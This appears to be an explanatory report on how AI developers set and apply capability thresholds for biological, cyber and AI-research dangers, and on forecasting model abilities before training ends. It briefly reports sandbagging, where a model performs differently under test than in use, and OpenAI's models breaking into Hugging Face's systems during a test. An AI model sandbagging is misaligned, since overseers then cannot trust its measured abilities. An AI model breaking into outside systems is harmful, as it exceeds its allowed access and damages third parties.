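# How AI developers judge dangerous and general capabilities, and how those judgements decide training, release, access and partnerships

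## What a capability threshold is and who applies it

On August 6, 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

The word "critical" comes from a policy that OpenAI first published in December 2023. Most large AI developers now have such a policy, called a safety framework. In it, the developer names abilities that could make a model dangerous, sets a level for each, called a capability threshold, and promises stronger protections for any model that reaches it. These protections, called safeguards, include training a model to refuse certain requests, classifiers (smaller models that screen questions and answers),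 monitoring, limits on who gets access, and security to prevent theft of the weights, the long list of numbers that make up a model. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The most common concerns in them are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research.

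Somebody then has to judge whether a given model is over the line, and often has to do so before the model is finished.

### The stages of a model's life

A developer first pretrains a language model on an enormous body of text, adjusting the weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but is a poor assistant. The developer then uses reinforcement learning (RL), which means setting the model tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and rewarding the attempts that succeed. Next, the developer's own staff and systems start to use the model (internal deployment). Customers usually start using it some time later (release, or external deployment). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides the process into three broader stages, research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety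 review before a model moves from one to the next.

Developers can judge a model's capabilities at almost any stage. Before pretraining, they have only a forecast and no model to test, but they still make decisions. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, delayed pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January to improve its safety and security measures first.

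During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, which testers can work with much as they would with a finished model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company selects a checkpoint for formal assessment if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. Assessment can also come before internal deployment, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on that review. OpenAI's framework also covers agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools, even if only its own staff will use them, provided they are a substantial advance on earlier models.

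Developers typically apply capability thresholds when they release a model, and OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release. The company can invalidate that assessment if it later lets customers train the model further on their own data, publishes the weights or adds a major feature. Testers also get better at elicitation, which means bringing out a model's best performance. OpenAI therefore treats the result of any one round of testing as a lower bound on what people will eventually get out of the model.

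A model can do harm outside the company developing it even before release. For years most of the attention went to release, because it seemed reasonable to assume that a model would do little harm outside the company if nobody outside could use it. But in July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's own models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. A month later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. By then it had paused some of its RL training for two weeks.

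### What a threshold measures

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of the large developers, defines capability thresholds as specific capabilities at which a model may pose unacceptable risk "absent mitigation measures". A threshold therefore applies to the model without its safeguards, which is why OpenAI runs its tests on a version that almost never refuses. A model well over a threshold can still be acceptable to release if its safeguards are good enough.

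Google DeepMind sets its thresholds by working backwards from severe harm. Its staff identify the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to such harm, then work out the smallest set of abilities a model would need for each. That set is the threshold, which the company calls a Critical Capability Level.

Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares capability thresholds with other kinds of threshold. A compute threshold is a set amount of computation used in training. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, a general-purpose model is treated by default as a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Compute is easy to measure, and a developer knows the figure in advance. But as algorithms improve, smaller training runs can produce capabilities that once required larger ones. A compute threshold will therefore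 miss some small dangerous models and include some large harmless ones. The Forum would use it at most as a first filter.

A risk threshold is a limit on expected harm, stated as a probability and a severity. Aviation regulators use one when they set an acceptable chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Risk is in principle the better thing to measure, because harm is what everybody is worried about, but frontier AI lacks aviation's decades of accident records and well-understood failure modes. The Forum considers capability thresholds a workable compromise, because capability is closer to the harm than compute is and easier to measure than risk. The Forum is the developers' association and is assessing its own members' practice, though its argument seems sound as far as it goes. It also concedes that a capability taken alone leaves out who will use the model and for what.

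Meta instead starts from catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, describes scenarios that would lead to them, and asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" one. Because of the word "uniquely", the verdict depends partly on what else is already available, so identical models could get different verdicts in different years.

A capability is what a model can do when somebody tries hard to get it to, while a behaviour, or propensity, is what it tends to do. A model might be able to write working attack software but refuse to in nearly every conversation. Capability is safer to measure for thresholds, because a determined user may find a way round the refusals and a thief with the weights can train them away. Behaviour still matters to the assessment. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies should define their risk tiers by capabilities and may add propensities.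 In its August report, Anthropic argues separately that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from their known misalignment (conduct at odds with what the developer intended) is low.

Capability and behaviour can be hard to separate. OpenAI lists "sandbagging" among the problems it is still researching. A sandbagging model performs differently under test than in real use, so its behaviour distorts the measurement of its ability. OpenAI's stated remedy is to find a testing method that overcomes this, or else to assume a cautious upper bound on the model's ability. Since August 2026 the company has also required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, so behaviour now affects some of the same decisions that capability thresholds were written for.

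### The if-then rule

A capability threshold takes effect through a conditional promise: if the model can do X, then safeguards Y must be in place before step Z. OpenAI's current framework has two levels for each kind of danger. OpenAI says that High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability could open new ones. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

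| If a model reaches | then OpenAI must have | before |
|---|---|---|
| High, biological and chemical | safeguards against misuse | external deployment |
| High, cybersecurity | safeguards against misuse | external deployment |
| High, cybersecurity | safeguards against the model itself going wrong | large-scale internal deployment |
| High, any of the three categories | security controls to the High standard | development goes on |
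| Critical, any of the three categories | safeguards and security controls to a Critical standard | any further development |

The third category is AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. At High it brings only the security requirement.

When OpenAI published the framework in April 2025, it had not specified a Critical standard, and it committed to halting development of any Critical model until it had. It expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. On August 18, 2026, eleven days after the announcement about Astra, OpenAI still described the revision as future work. On September 1, it designated Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026). The condition for the most serious rule was therefore met before OpenAI had published in full what the rule required. OpenAI did impose new controls in August and held back work that didn't meet them,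 but it did not identify those controls as the missing standard in its August 7 statement.

Anthropic's rule once looked like the stricter of the two, but it also allowed some leeway. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, let the company deploy a model if it was far enough below the thresholds, or if it was above one and the stronger safeguards were ready. If Anthropic found that a model needed those safeguards and could not put them in place at once, it committed to act promptly to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level, which is a weaker commitment than having the safeguards in place beforehand.

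AI companies use similar terms but make different commitments. Of the twelve companies in METR's comparison, nine have capability thresholds, nine state conditions under which they would stop a deployment, and eight state conditions under which they would stop development. Elon Musk's company xAI is among those that state conditions for stopping deployment but not development. METR made this count in December 2025, and Anthropic has since rewritten the policy it covered, version 2.2.

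At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed applying the same kind of conditional rule across the industry. Companies would share common limits on capability, and each would show that its safeguards are adequate whenever one of its models is about to pass a limit. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

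### Where the frameworks came from

Developers withheld models because of their capabilities before they had written rules for doing so. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, and withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce spam and false news. It published a small version first, then released larger ones over the following months while watching for misuse, and released the largest in November. OpenAI had no capability threshold for these decisions, meaning that it had no written level that GPT-2 had reached and no test result that would have settled whether to continue the release.

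METR proposed written policies in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first one on September 19. OpenAI published a "beta" version of its own in December. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That same month, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, agreeing to publish such policies, and four more signed later. METR counted only twelve published policies by December 2025, so many signatories had apparently either not published one or published something METR did not count.

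Anthropic has revised its policy most often. The version history on its website (Anthropic, 2026) runs from 1.0 through 2.0 (October 2024), 2.1 (March 2025) and 2.2 (May 2025) to a complete rewrite, version 3.0, on February 24, 2026. Versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 followed between April and May, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on July 8. Some revisions were administrative, but others moved or redefined a threshold. Version 2.1 split the threshold for automated AI research in two and added one for state weapons programmes, 3.1 clarified what counts as doubling the pace of AI progress, and 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Comparing two of Anthropic's verdicts therefore requires checking which version applied to each.

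Under version 3.0, Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports that quantify the risk across all its deployed models, along with a roadmap of safety goals. Quantifying risk is a step towards the risk thresholds that the Frontier Model Forum had thought impractical a year earlier, although a company can report a risk without committing to a limit on it.

Anthropic has been fairly open about how the early versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy worked in practice. With version 2.0, it disclosed several lapses from the first year, including a round of tests that finished three days late and some evaluations that left out basic elicitation techniques. It judged that all of these lapses posed minimal risk. It also lengthened the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six, saying that the tight deadline had led to rushed work. That may well be right, but Anthropic was assessing its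 own compliance, and it relaxed a deadline it had missed.

OpenAI has been slower to revise its framework. Version 2 dates from April 15, 2025, and no later version seems to have appeared, although OpenAI announced a revision in August 2026. Version 2 dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, which OpenAI said had played no part in its decisions. For other developers, METR's December 2025 list includes version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework, Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework.

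Setting capability thresholds began as a voluntary practice but now has some legal backing. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and comply with a framework that describes how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its legal duties and described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation, including internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that it serves as the company's framework under the California act, so a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework would seem to remain voluntary.

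### Who decides

OpenAI has the most fully described procedure. Before a deployment, staff run a set of automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper investigation, for instance by outside experts. It is to use "holistic judgment" on all the available evidence, so the test scores alone do not settle the decision. If the model is over a threshold, a Safeguards Report follows, and the group judges whether the protections are sufficient.

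The advisory group only makes a recommendation on that question. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects it, and the board's Safety and Security Committee provides oversight. According to OpenAI (2025), the committee was announced in May 2024 and has oversight of major model releases. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with exceptions for sensitive material. OpenAI's account of November 2026 is more loosely worded, saying that its determinations at each stage "may be reviewed" with the advisory group.

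There is some doubt about who prepares the evidence. The first framework made a dedicated Preparedness team responsible for the research, evaluations and regular reports. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded this team in July 2026, shortly before the Astra decision. OpenAI disputes that and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

At Anthropic, the central role belongs to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive responsible for the policy across the company. Under version 2.2, this officer and the chief executive together made the final decision on whether a model had reached a threshold. If they chose to go ahead, they informed the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect part of its board. Version 3.2, of April 2026, gave the trust new powers to request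 an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and it entitles the trustees to regular briefings. These changes let the trust find out whether a judgement was sound, but they do not let it make the judgement itself.

Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 provided that when a model sets off an early-warning test, internal councils such as the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council review and approve the plan for dealing with it. Meta's framework, from the same month, leaves the decision to a leadership team, which can ask for more testing, require further safeguards, or approve the model for development or release. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison have some provision for accountability, but at these four companies the people who apply the threshold work for the company that wrote it and wants to release the model.

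## How the thresholds are worded and what counts as crossing one

The people who judge whether a model has crossed a threshold work from short texts. OpenAI defines Critical cyber capability in one sentence. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the policy for Google DeepMind's models, has an even shorter threshold for cyberattacks: "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the successor to its Frontier AI Framework, is longer because Meta describes the attacks it has in mind and some of the tests.

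The table below gives the main biological, chemical and cyber thresholds at these three companies. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and a hardened system is one with extra defences.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model makes possible | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High, biology and chemistry | novices with a basic technical background | creating a known threat | the tools of 2021 |
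| OpenAI, Critical, biology and chemistry | an expert, or nobody if the model works alone | a highly dangerous novel threat, or the whole production of a regulated or novel biological one | not stated |
| Google, CBRN uplift level 1 | actors with low to medium resources | additional expected harm on a severe scale | no generative AI |
| Meta, CB 1 | small groups with low or moderate skill | known weapons of medium impact | no general-purpose AI |
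| Meta, CB 2 and CB 3 | highly skilled groups with ample resources | high-impact weapons, known (CB 2) or novel (CB 3) | no general-purpose AI |
| OpenAI, High, cyber | not stated | automated attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automated discovery and use of relevant flaws | existing bottlenecks |
| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | not stated | high-impact attacks with additional expected harm on a severe scale | no generative AI |
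| Meta, Cyber 2 | not stated | finding and exploiting flaws that would take an expert team a month or more to find | the cost and time without frontier AI |

Anthropic also separates known chemical and biological weapons (its CB-1 threshold) from novel ones (CB-2).

### Attackers, baselines and harm

OpenAI sorts biological attackers by skill, while Google sorts them by resources. A trained microbiologist with no money therefore falls within Google's threshold but would not count as a novice under OpenAI's.

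This matters most for a model that helps experts but is of little use to novices, perhaps because its advice assumes years of laboratory practice. Suppose such a model helped experts make a known pathogen much faster. Read literally, OpenAI's High threshold would not cover it, because the model gives novices little help. Critical would not cover it either, because the pathogen is not new and people still do the work. Meta has a category for this case, CB 2, which includes a skilled and well-funded group scaling up production of a known high-impact agent. OpenAI's advisory group could still call the model High, since it is free to weigh all the evidence, but it would be going beyond the threshold's wording.

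Uplift also has to be measured against a baseline, and all three companies chose one from before today's AI models. If a company instead compared each model with the previous one, and each made an amateur ten per cent more likely to succeed, no single model would look alarming, but after ten models the amateur's chances would have more than doubled. A fixed baseline includes this accumulated change, but it also counts help that anyone could already get from a rival's model. It is also getting harder to test against, because ordinary search engines now return answers written by AI.

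Meta's previous framework used a "uniquely enable" test, which excluded help that was already available elsewhere. Under the new version, a model is High if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario, which is an easier test to meet. One route to Critical still uses "uniquely", but it also requires Meta to find that it cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. Critical is therefore not purely a capability threshold, because on this route it depends partly on the available safeguards.

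The companies also connect capability to harm in different ways. Applying Google's thresholds involves judging expected harm, which is probability multiplied by severity, so its staff need some idea of how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed. This makes Google's thresholds close to risk thresholds, although Google doesn't define "severe" with a number.

OpenAI's two frameworks put different figures on harm. The Preparedness Framework refers to thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the Frontier Governance Framework, a legal document, includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Yet the top two tiers for biology and cyber in the Frontier Governance Framework repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical definitions almost word for word. The same capability thresholds are unlikely to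 have come from such different amounts of harm. More likely, OpenAI's staff set the thresholds by judging which abilities would be alarming, and the figures describe the sort of disaster they had in mind.

The High threshold for cyber does not specify an attacker, but the matching tier in the legal document refers to "small organizations". Helping a large intelligence agency do slightly more of what it already does would therefore be weak evidence that a model has reached that tier.

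### OpenAI's definition of Critical cyber capability

An exploit is a working method of using a flaw in software to attack it. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about, so no fix exists. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model can reach Critical in either of two ways:

- **Finding flaws.** Without human intervention, a model with tools can find unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and develop working exploits for them.
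- **Running attacks.** The model can devise and carry out novel attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI reasons that someone with exploits for all software could cause a catastrophe alone, by hacking military or industrial systems or OpenAI itself, and that novel attacks are dangerous because defenders cannot predict them. The High threshold is lower on almost every element. The targets need only be "reasonably hardened", and the methods can be familiar if the model automates them.

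OpenAI has not always defined Critical in the same words. Its September 1, 2026 post on Astra explained the threshold to general readers as finding and exploiting unknown flaws "without a person guiding each step", which is looser than the framework's "without human intervention". A model that needs a hint from an engineer every few hours would fit the post's explanation but not the framework's definition. The framework presumably governs, at least until OpenAI finishes the rewrite that Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August. In November, Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó un modelo de IA que halló 81 fallas graves* (2026) still described Critical in terms of zero-day attacks on well-protected systems without human intervention.

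Even with the wording settled, some models would be hard to classify. One example is a model that produces a working exploit in one run out of twenty. OpenAI's definition is based on what a model "can" do and includes no success rate. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At p = 5%, this is 40% for ten attempts, 64% for twenty and 95% for fifty-nine.

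Whether the attacker can make fifty-nine attempts depends on the task. Somebody looking for flaws can run the model against a private copy of the software, check automatically whether an exploit works, and discard the failures. For that purpose, a 5% success rate is nearly as good as certainty, and it would be reasonable to count the model as capable. In an attack on a live network, an early failure may alert the defenders and end the operation, so the same success rate is much less useful. Repeated attempts also don't help if the 5% comes from a model that solves one task in twenty every time and never solves the other nineteen.

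A model can cross the threshold even if it needs special tools. The framework uses the term "tool-augmented" for finding flaws, and OpenAI tests with the best scaffolds available, a scaffold being the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps. This makes it hard to tell how much of a result is due to the tools. One approach is to change only the model. Infobae reports such a comparison for GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's model for security specialists. GPT-6 Cyber produced working attacks for 948 flaws in the kernel (the core) of the Linux operating system, compared with 166 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in the same test setup. The setup alone cannot explain a difference that large. But OpenAI designed and ran the test, and Linux's source code is public. OpenAI's phrase "the right tools and access" does not specify whether a model should count as crossing the threshold if it needs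 to read its target's source code.

The definition refers to "the model", which leaves unclear whether it covers a case where many agents succeed and one fails. If the agents work separately, they are making more attempts, and the arithmetic above applies. If they divide the work, with some searching for flaws while others test exploits, the group may manage attacks that no number of separate attempts would. Attackers could organise copies of a model in the same way, so it is sensible to treat the team as another scaffold and count its success. Google similarly tries to assess the systems that people are likely to build with a model. Cost is a better reason to doubt that the team's success should count, because a thousand agents might cost more than a team of human experts, and then the model has not made the attack any easier to afford. Meta's cyber scenarios require significantly lower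 cost or time than would be feasible without frontier AI, whereas OpenAI's Critical definition does not mention cost.

"Many" is the vaguest term, because it could refer to flaws, software products or installed systems. SecurityWeek reported that in OpenAI's tests Astra escaped from a browser's sandbox, the barrier that isolates web pages from the computer, and separately took full control of a hardened operating system. Both results are serious, and they cover two kinds of software. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* gives much larger numbers for the later model, but still from only two products: 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, and exploits for 588 previously unknown flaws in the Linux kernel.

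"Critical systems" suggests counting systems, so a thousand flaws in one browser would show depth without breadth. But the Linux kernel runs on servers and Android phones worldwide, so one exploit for it can threaten a great many installed systems. The text doesn't make clear whether to count products or installed systems. A company could reasonably call two products "many" if they were very different and the model had found both attacks without special preparation, because success on further products would then be likely. The company should state that this is an inference from a sample. A model that clearly fell short on breadth could still reach Critical by running novel attacks, because that part of the definition has no "many" requirement.

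### Words and numbers

A numerical threshold would avoid most of these arguments. xAI's Risk Management Framework sets numerical limits on scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Most thresholds at the other companies are in words, mainly because nobody can directly test for the harm they are worried about. No company can ask volunteers to make a biological weapon, and no set of practice targets includes every kind of system that an attacker might choose. Companies can automatically score only proxies, such as answers to questions about laboratory problems.

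Meta publishes one of its numbers along with the procedure around it. Testers give the model simple capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which it has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. Each has a single target with minimal defences, and the model gets ten independent attempts. If its chance of at least one success is below 75% in every category of challenge, Meta concludes that the cyber risk is "moderate or lower". If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it High and holds back the deployment until the model has been through harder tests. (One sentence of the procedure sends models on to the harder tests when they score *below* the threshold, which is presumably a drafting error.)

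Anyone with the test results can check this verdict, and the rule sensibly puts the burden on Meta, which cannot release a model while it is still undecided. The rule is also quite strict in one respect. If all the challenges are equally hard, a model that succeeds in only about 13% of single attempts would reach 75% over ten, which is enough to trigger the harder tests. The choice of ten attempts matters just as much, since an attacker who can try fifty times has no reason to stop at ten. A model that succeeds once in twenty runs would score 40% over ten attempts and need no further testing, but over thirty attempts it would score 79% and get the provisional High rating.

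Numerical thresholds also go out of date. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public benchmark for turning known flaws into exploits. A perfect score doesn't show how much more a model can do. Some of the benchmark's material may also have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built an internal test from recently disclosed flaws. If OpenAI's policy had defined the threshold as an ExploitBench score, the company would have had to change the policy to use the better test.

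Training can distort a model's test score, whether or not the developer intends it. The usual worry is that training on tasks similar to the test will inflate the score. When the test measures a danger threshold, the developer may also be tempted to lower the score, because a low score means fewer restrictions. Meta withholds some of its tests from the teams that train its models so that the models aren't trained to fit those tests.

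Scores on another test, ExploitGym, show how arbitrary a cut-off can be. The test measures whether a model can exploit a particular flaw. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% and its predecessor 32.1%, according to Infobae. OpenAI rates the newer model Critical and the older one High. A 40% threshold for Critical would match both ratings, but so would 35% or 45%, and OpenAI would have no better reason to choose one than another.

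Thresholds described in words avoid the problems of numerical ones, but the company has to decide what the words mean. Google admits that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". An outsider who disagrees about whether an attack was "novel" has no score to cite, and the company may be making the decision in the week it hopes to launch the model. Adding an example doesn't always make the wording clearer. For its higher cyber rating, Meta looks for "reliable and consistent success" on realistic challenges, yet one of its examples is completing a single network attack once in ten attempts without setting off an alarm. A defender might well consider that dangerous, but most people would not call it reliable.

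In practice the companies use numerical thresholds to screen models and worded ones to reach the final verdict. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" on its automated tests in advance. If a model stays below them, the company's advisory group may conclude without further testing that it is not High. If the model reaches them, the group can order what OpenAI calls a deep dive, such as expert attempts to misuse the model or laboratory studies. The automated tests come first because low scores are more informative than high ones. A model that fails easy exercises, even after testers have tried hard to get its best performance, is unlikely to manage a real attack, but one that passes them may still fail against a defended network. OpenAI likewise says in its legal framework that some evaluations can help rule a threshold out, but that passing them does not establish that the model has reached it.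 Combining numbers and words seems right, provided that the company publishes its cut-offs and explains any verdict that goes against them.

### Early warnings and safety margins

Because a model can improve between tests, Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its Critical Capability Levels. A model that reaches an alert threshold might reach the Critical Capability Level before Google's next full assessment. Google carries out a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model, and again for a later version if the gain in ability could undermine Google's case that the risk is acceptable.

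The faster models improve, the further below the threshold an alert should be. If scores rise by r points a month and tests are T months apart, the gap has to be at least r × T points, and should be somewhat larger because people will find better ways of using the model after the test. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, a rise of about 16 points a month. A company with a threshold at 75% and an alert at 50%, testing only those two models, would have had no warning. Some of the difference may come from comparing a general model with one specialised for programming, but the gap has to allow for specialised models too.

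By the same arithmetic, Anthropic doubled the gap it needed for any given pace of progress when it lengthened the interval between its tests from three months to six in 2024. Even a correct average pace can be misleading because scores rise unevenly, and a new training method can produce most of a year's gain in one model.

If progress speeds up, Google can test more often or move its alerts. It can also move an alert after a model has set it off, if staff judge that the model is still far from the Critical Capability Level and the risk is acceptable. Some flexibility is reasonable, because an alert that goes off for every model soon stops being useful. But Google does not publish its alert levels in the framework, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether Google moved an alert because the original estimate was wrong or because it was inconvenient.

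Google's new Tracked Capability Levels are also lower than the Critical ones but are not early warnings. The CBRN level covers models that create a material risk of attacks with "significant but not severe harm". A model that reaches it needs safeguards in proportion to that smaller harm, even if no model is likely to reach the Critical level soon.

OpenAI instead applies its margin when judging a model, and has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out. By December 2025, Axios reported, it was preparing and testing as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. A company that uses a wide margin will sometimes restrict a model that was never dangerous, which will most affect security researchers and biologists doing legitimate work.

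A margin also has to leave time to build the safeguards, so OpenAI starts on them once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before the formal decision. In June 2025 it warned that its models were approaching the High threshold in biology, and in July it released ChatGPT Agent, which it rated High. A month is very little time to design and test new protections, but OpenAI had already begun strengthening its safeguards when it gave the warning.

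## Predicting what a model will be able to do before training ends

A developer that starts on safeguards early has to judge a model before it is finished. Nobody can tell directly from a training plan whether a model will be able to break into a hardened system, so forecasters work in three steps. They use the amount of computation in training to predict how well the model will predict text, use that to predict its test scores, and judge from the scores whether it will be dangerous. The first step works well, the second works inconsistently, and the third rests on very little data.

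### From computation to loss

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave the token that came next a probability of p, its error on that token is −ln p. The error is 0 at a probability of 100%, 0.69 at 50%, and 4.6 at 1%. A model's loss, also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity, is its average error over text it did not see in training, so a lower loss is better.

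Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues showed in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss falls along a smooth curve as models, datasets and computing budgets grow. The most widely used formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model gets, because nobody could predict every word of a text. Researchers find E, A, B, α and β by training many small models and fitting the curve to their results. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a computing budget limits the product of N and D.

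Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Using ten times the weights and ten times the tokens takes a hundred times the computation and lowers the loss to about 1.81, so a small reduction in loss can require far more computation.

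OpenAI tested this kind of forecast on GPT-4. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), staff trained smaller models with the same methods, each using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. They then fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is the final loss, C is computation, b is negative and c is the loss that more computation cannot remove. They predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after its training began, without using any partial results from that training, and the prediction was very close.

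The forecast depended on OpenAI using the same methods for the small models and the large one. A new architecture or a better mix of data changes the constants, so the company has to train small models again to find the new ones. When the methods stay the same, companies can forecast loss well enough to plan enormous training runs around it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

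### From loss to test scores

OpenAI also tried to predict how GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, using smaller models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate (the share of attempts at a problem that succeed). Staff left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered their predictions before training ended. The predictions were good for most groups, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one.

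This method works only if small models sometimes succeed. If a small model fails every attempt at a problem, its measured pass rate is zero, which has no finite logarithm, so there is no curve to extend. This seriously limits the method's use for capability thresholds, because developers worry most about abilities that no earlier model has shown.

OpenAI's report also includes a trend that reversed. In a task called hindsight neglect, a model reads about a gamble that was a bad bet but happened to pay off, and has to judge whether taking it was the right decision. Earlier models had got worse at this as they grew larger, so anyone extending that trend would have expected GPT-4 to do even worse, but it did very well.

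Scores can also jump while the loss falls smoothly. Suppose a task takes fifty steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task in about 0.5% of attempts. At 95% per step it completes 8%, and at 99% it completes 61%. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many apparently sudden abilities result from this kind of all-or-nothing scoring, and that progress looks gradual if researchers give partial credit. Forecasters can therefore track reliability on single steps long before whole attempts succeed. Defenders still have to prepare for sudden changes, because an attack that requires every step to work does become possible rather suddenly.

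Forecasts of scores on ordinary knowledge tests have been close. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's researchers predicted the loss on the correct answers to a set of science questions, then converted that loss into a percentage score. They report that the method extrapolated over four orders of magnitude of computation and only slightly underestimated the largest model's score. Bhagia, Liu, Wettig and colleagues used a similar method in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024). Their small models used 1% of the computation of the two target models, and their forecasts were within two percentage points of the actual scores on four multiple-choice tests.

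Those four tests were among the easier ones to predict. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho examined a wider set of tasks and found that scores followed a simple scaling trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment, such as using a different dataset to measure the loss, could completely change the trend.

One reason is that test scores depend on what is in the training data as well as how much of it there is. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) reports that, in controlled comparisons of training datasets, word overlap between the data and a test predicted the scores. Two models with the same loss on general text could therefore score differently on a biology test because one was trained on more biology, and a developer who knew only the loss would miss the difference.

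All of these forecasts also leave out reinforcement learning (RL), the later training that now produces much of a model's skill. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri, Madaan, Tiwari and colleagues fitted S-shaped curves to the results of RL runs and successfully predicted the final result of a run of 100,000 processor-hours from its earlier part. They measured performance on held-out problems similar to those in training, so the result is encouraging for predicting how well a model will do at the tasks it is trained on, but is weaker evidence about abilities that nobody trained for.

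### From test scores to dangerous ability

Tests that set a model long tasks with tools are closer to what the thresholds describe than multiple-choice questions are. In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues predicted scores on such tests of programming, cybersecurity and AI research engineering in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They expected the best systems to solve 87% of the programming test, SWE-bench Verified, by the start of 2026. Anthropic reported in late November 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 had solved 80.9%, so the forecast was about six points off, a respectable error over most of a year.

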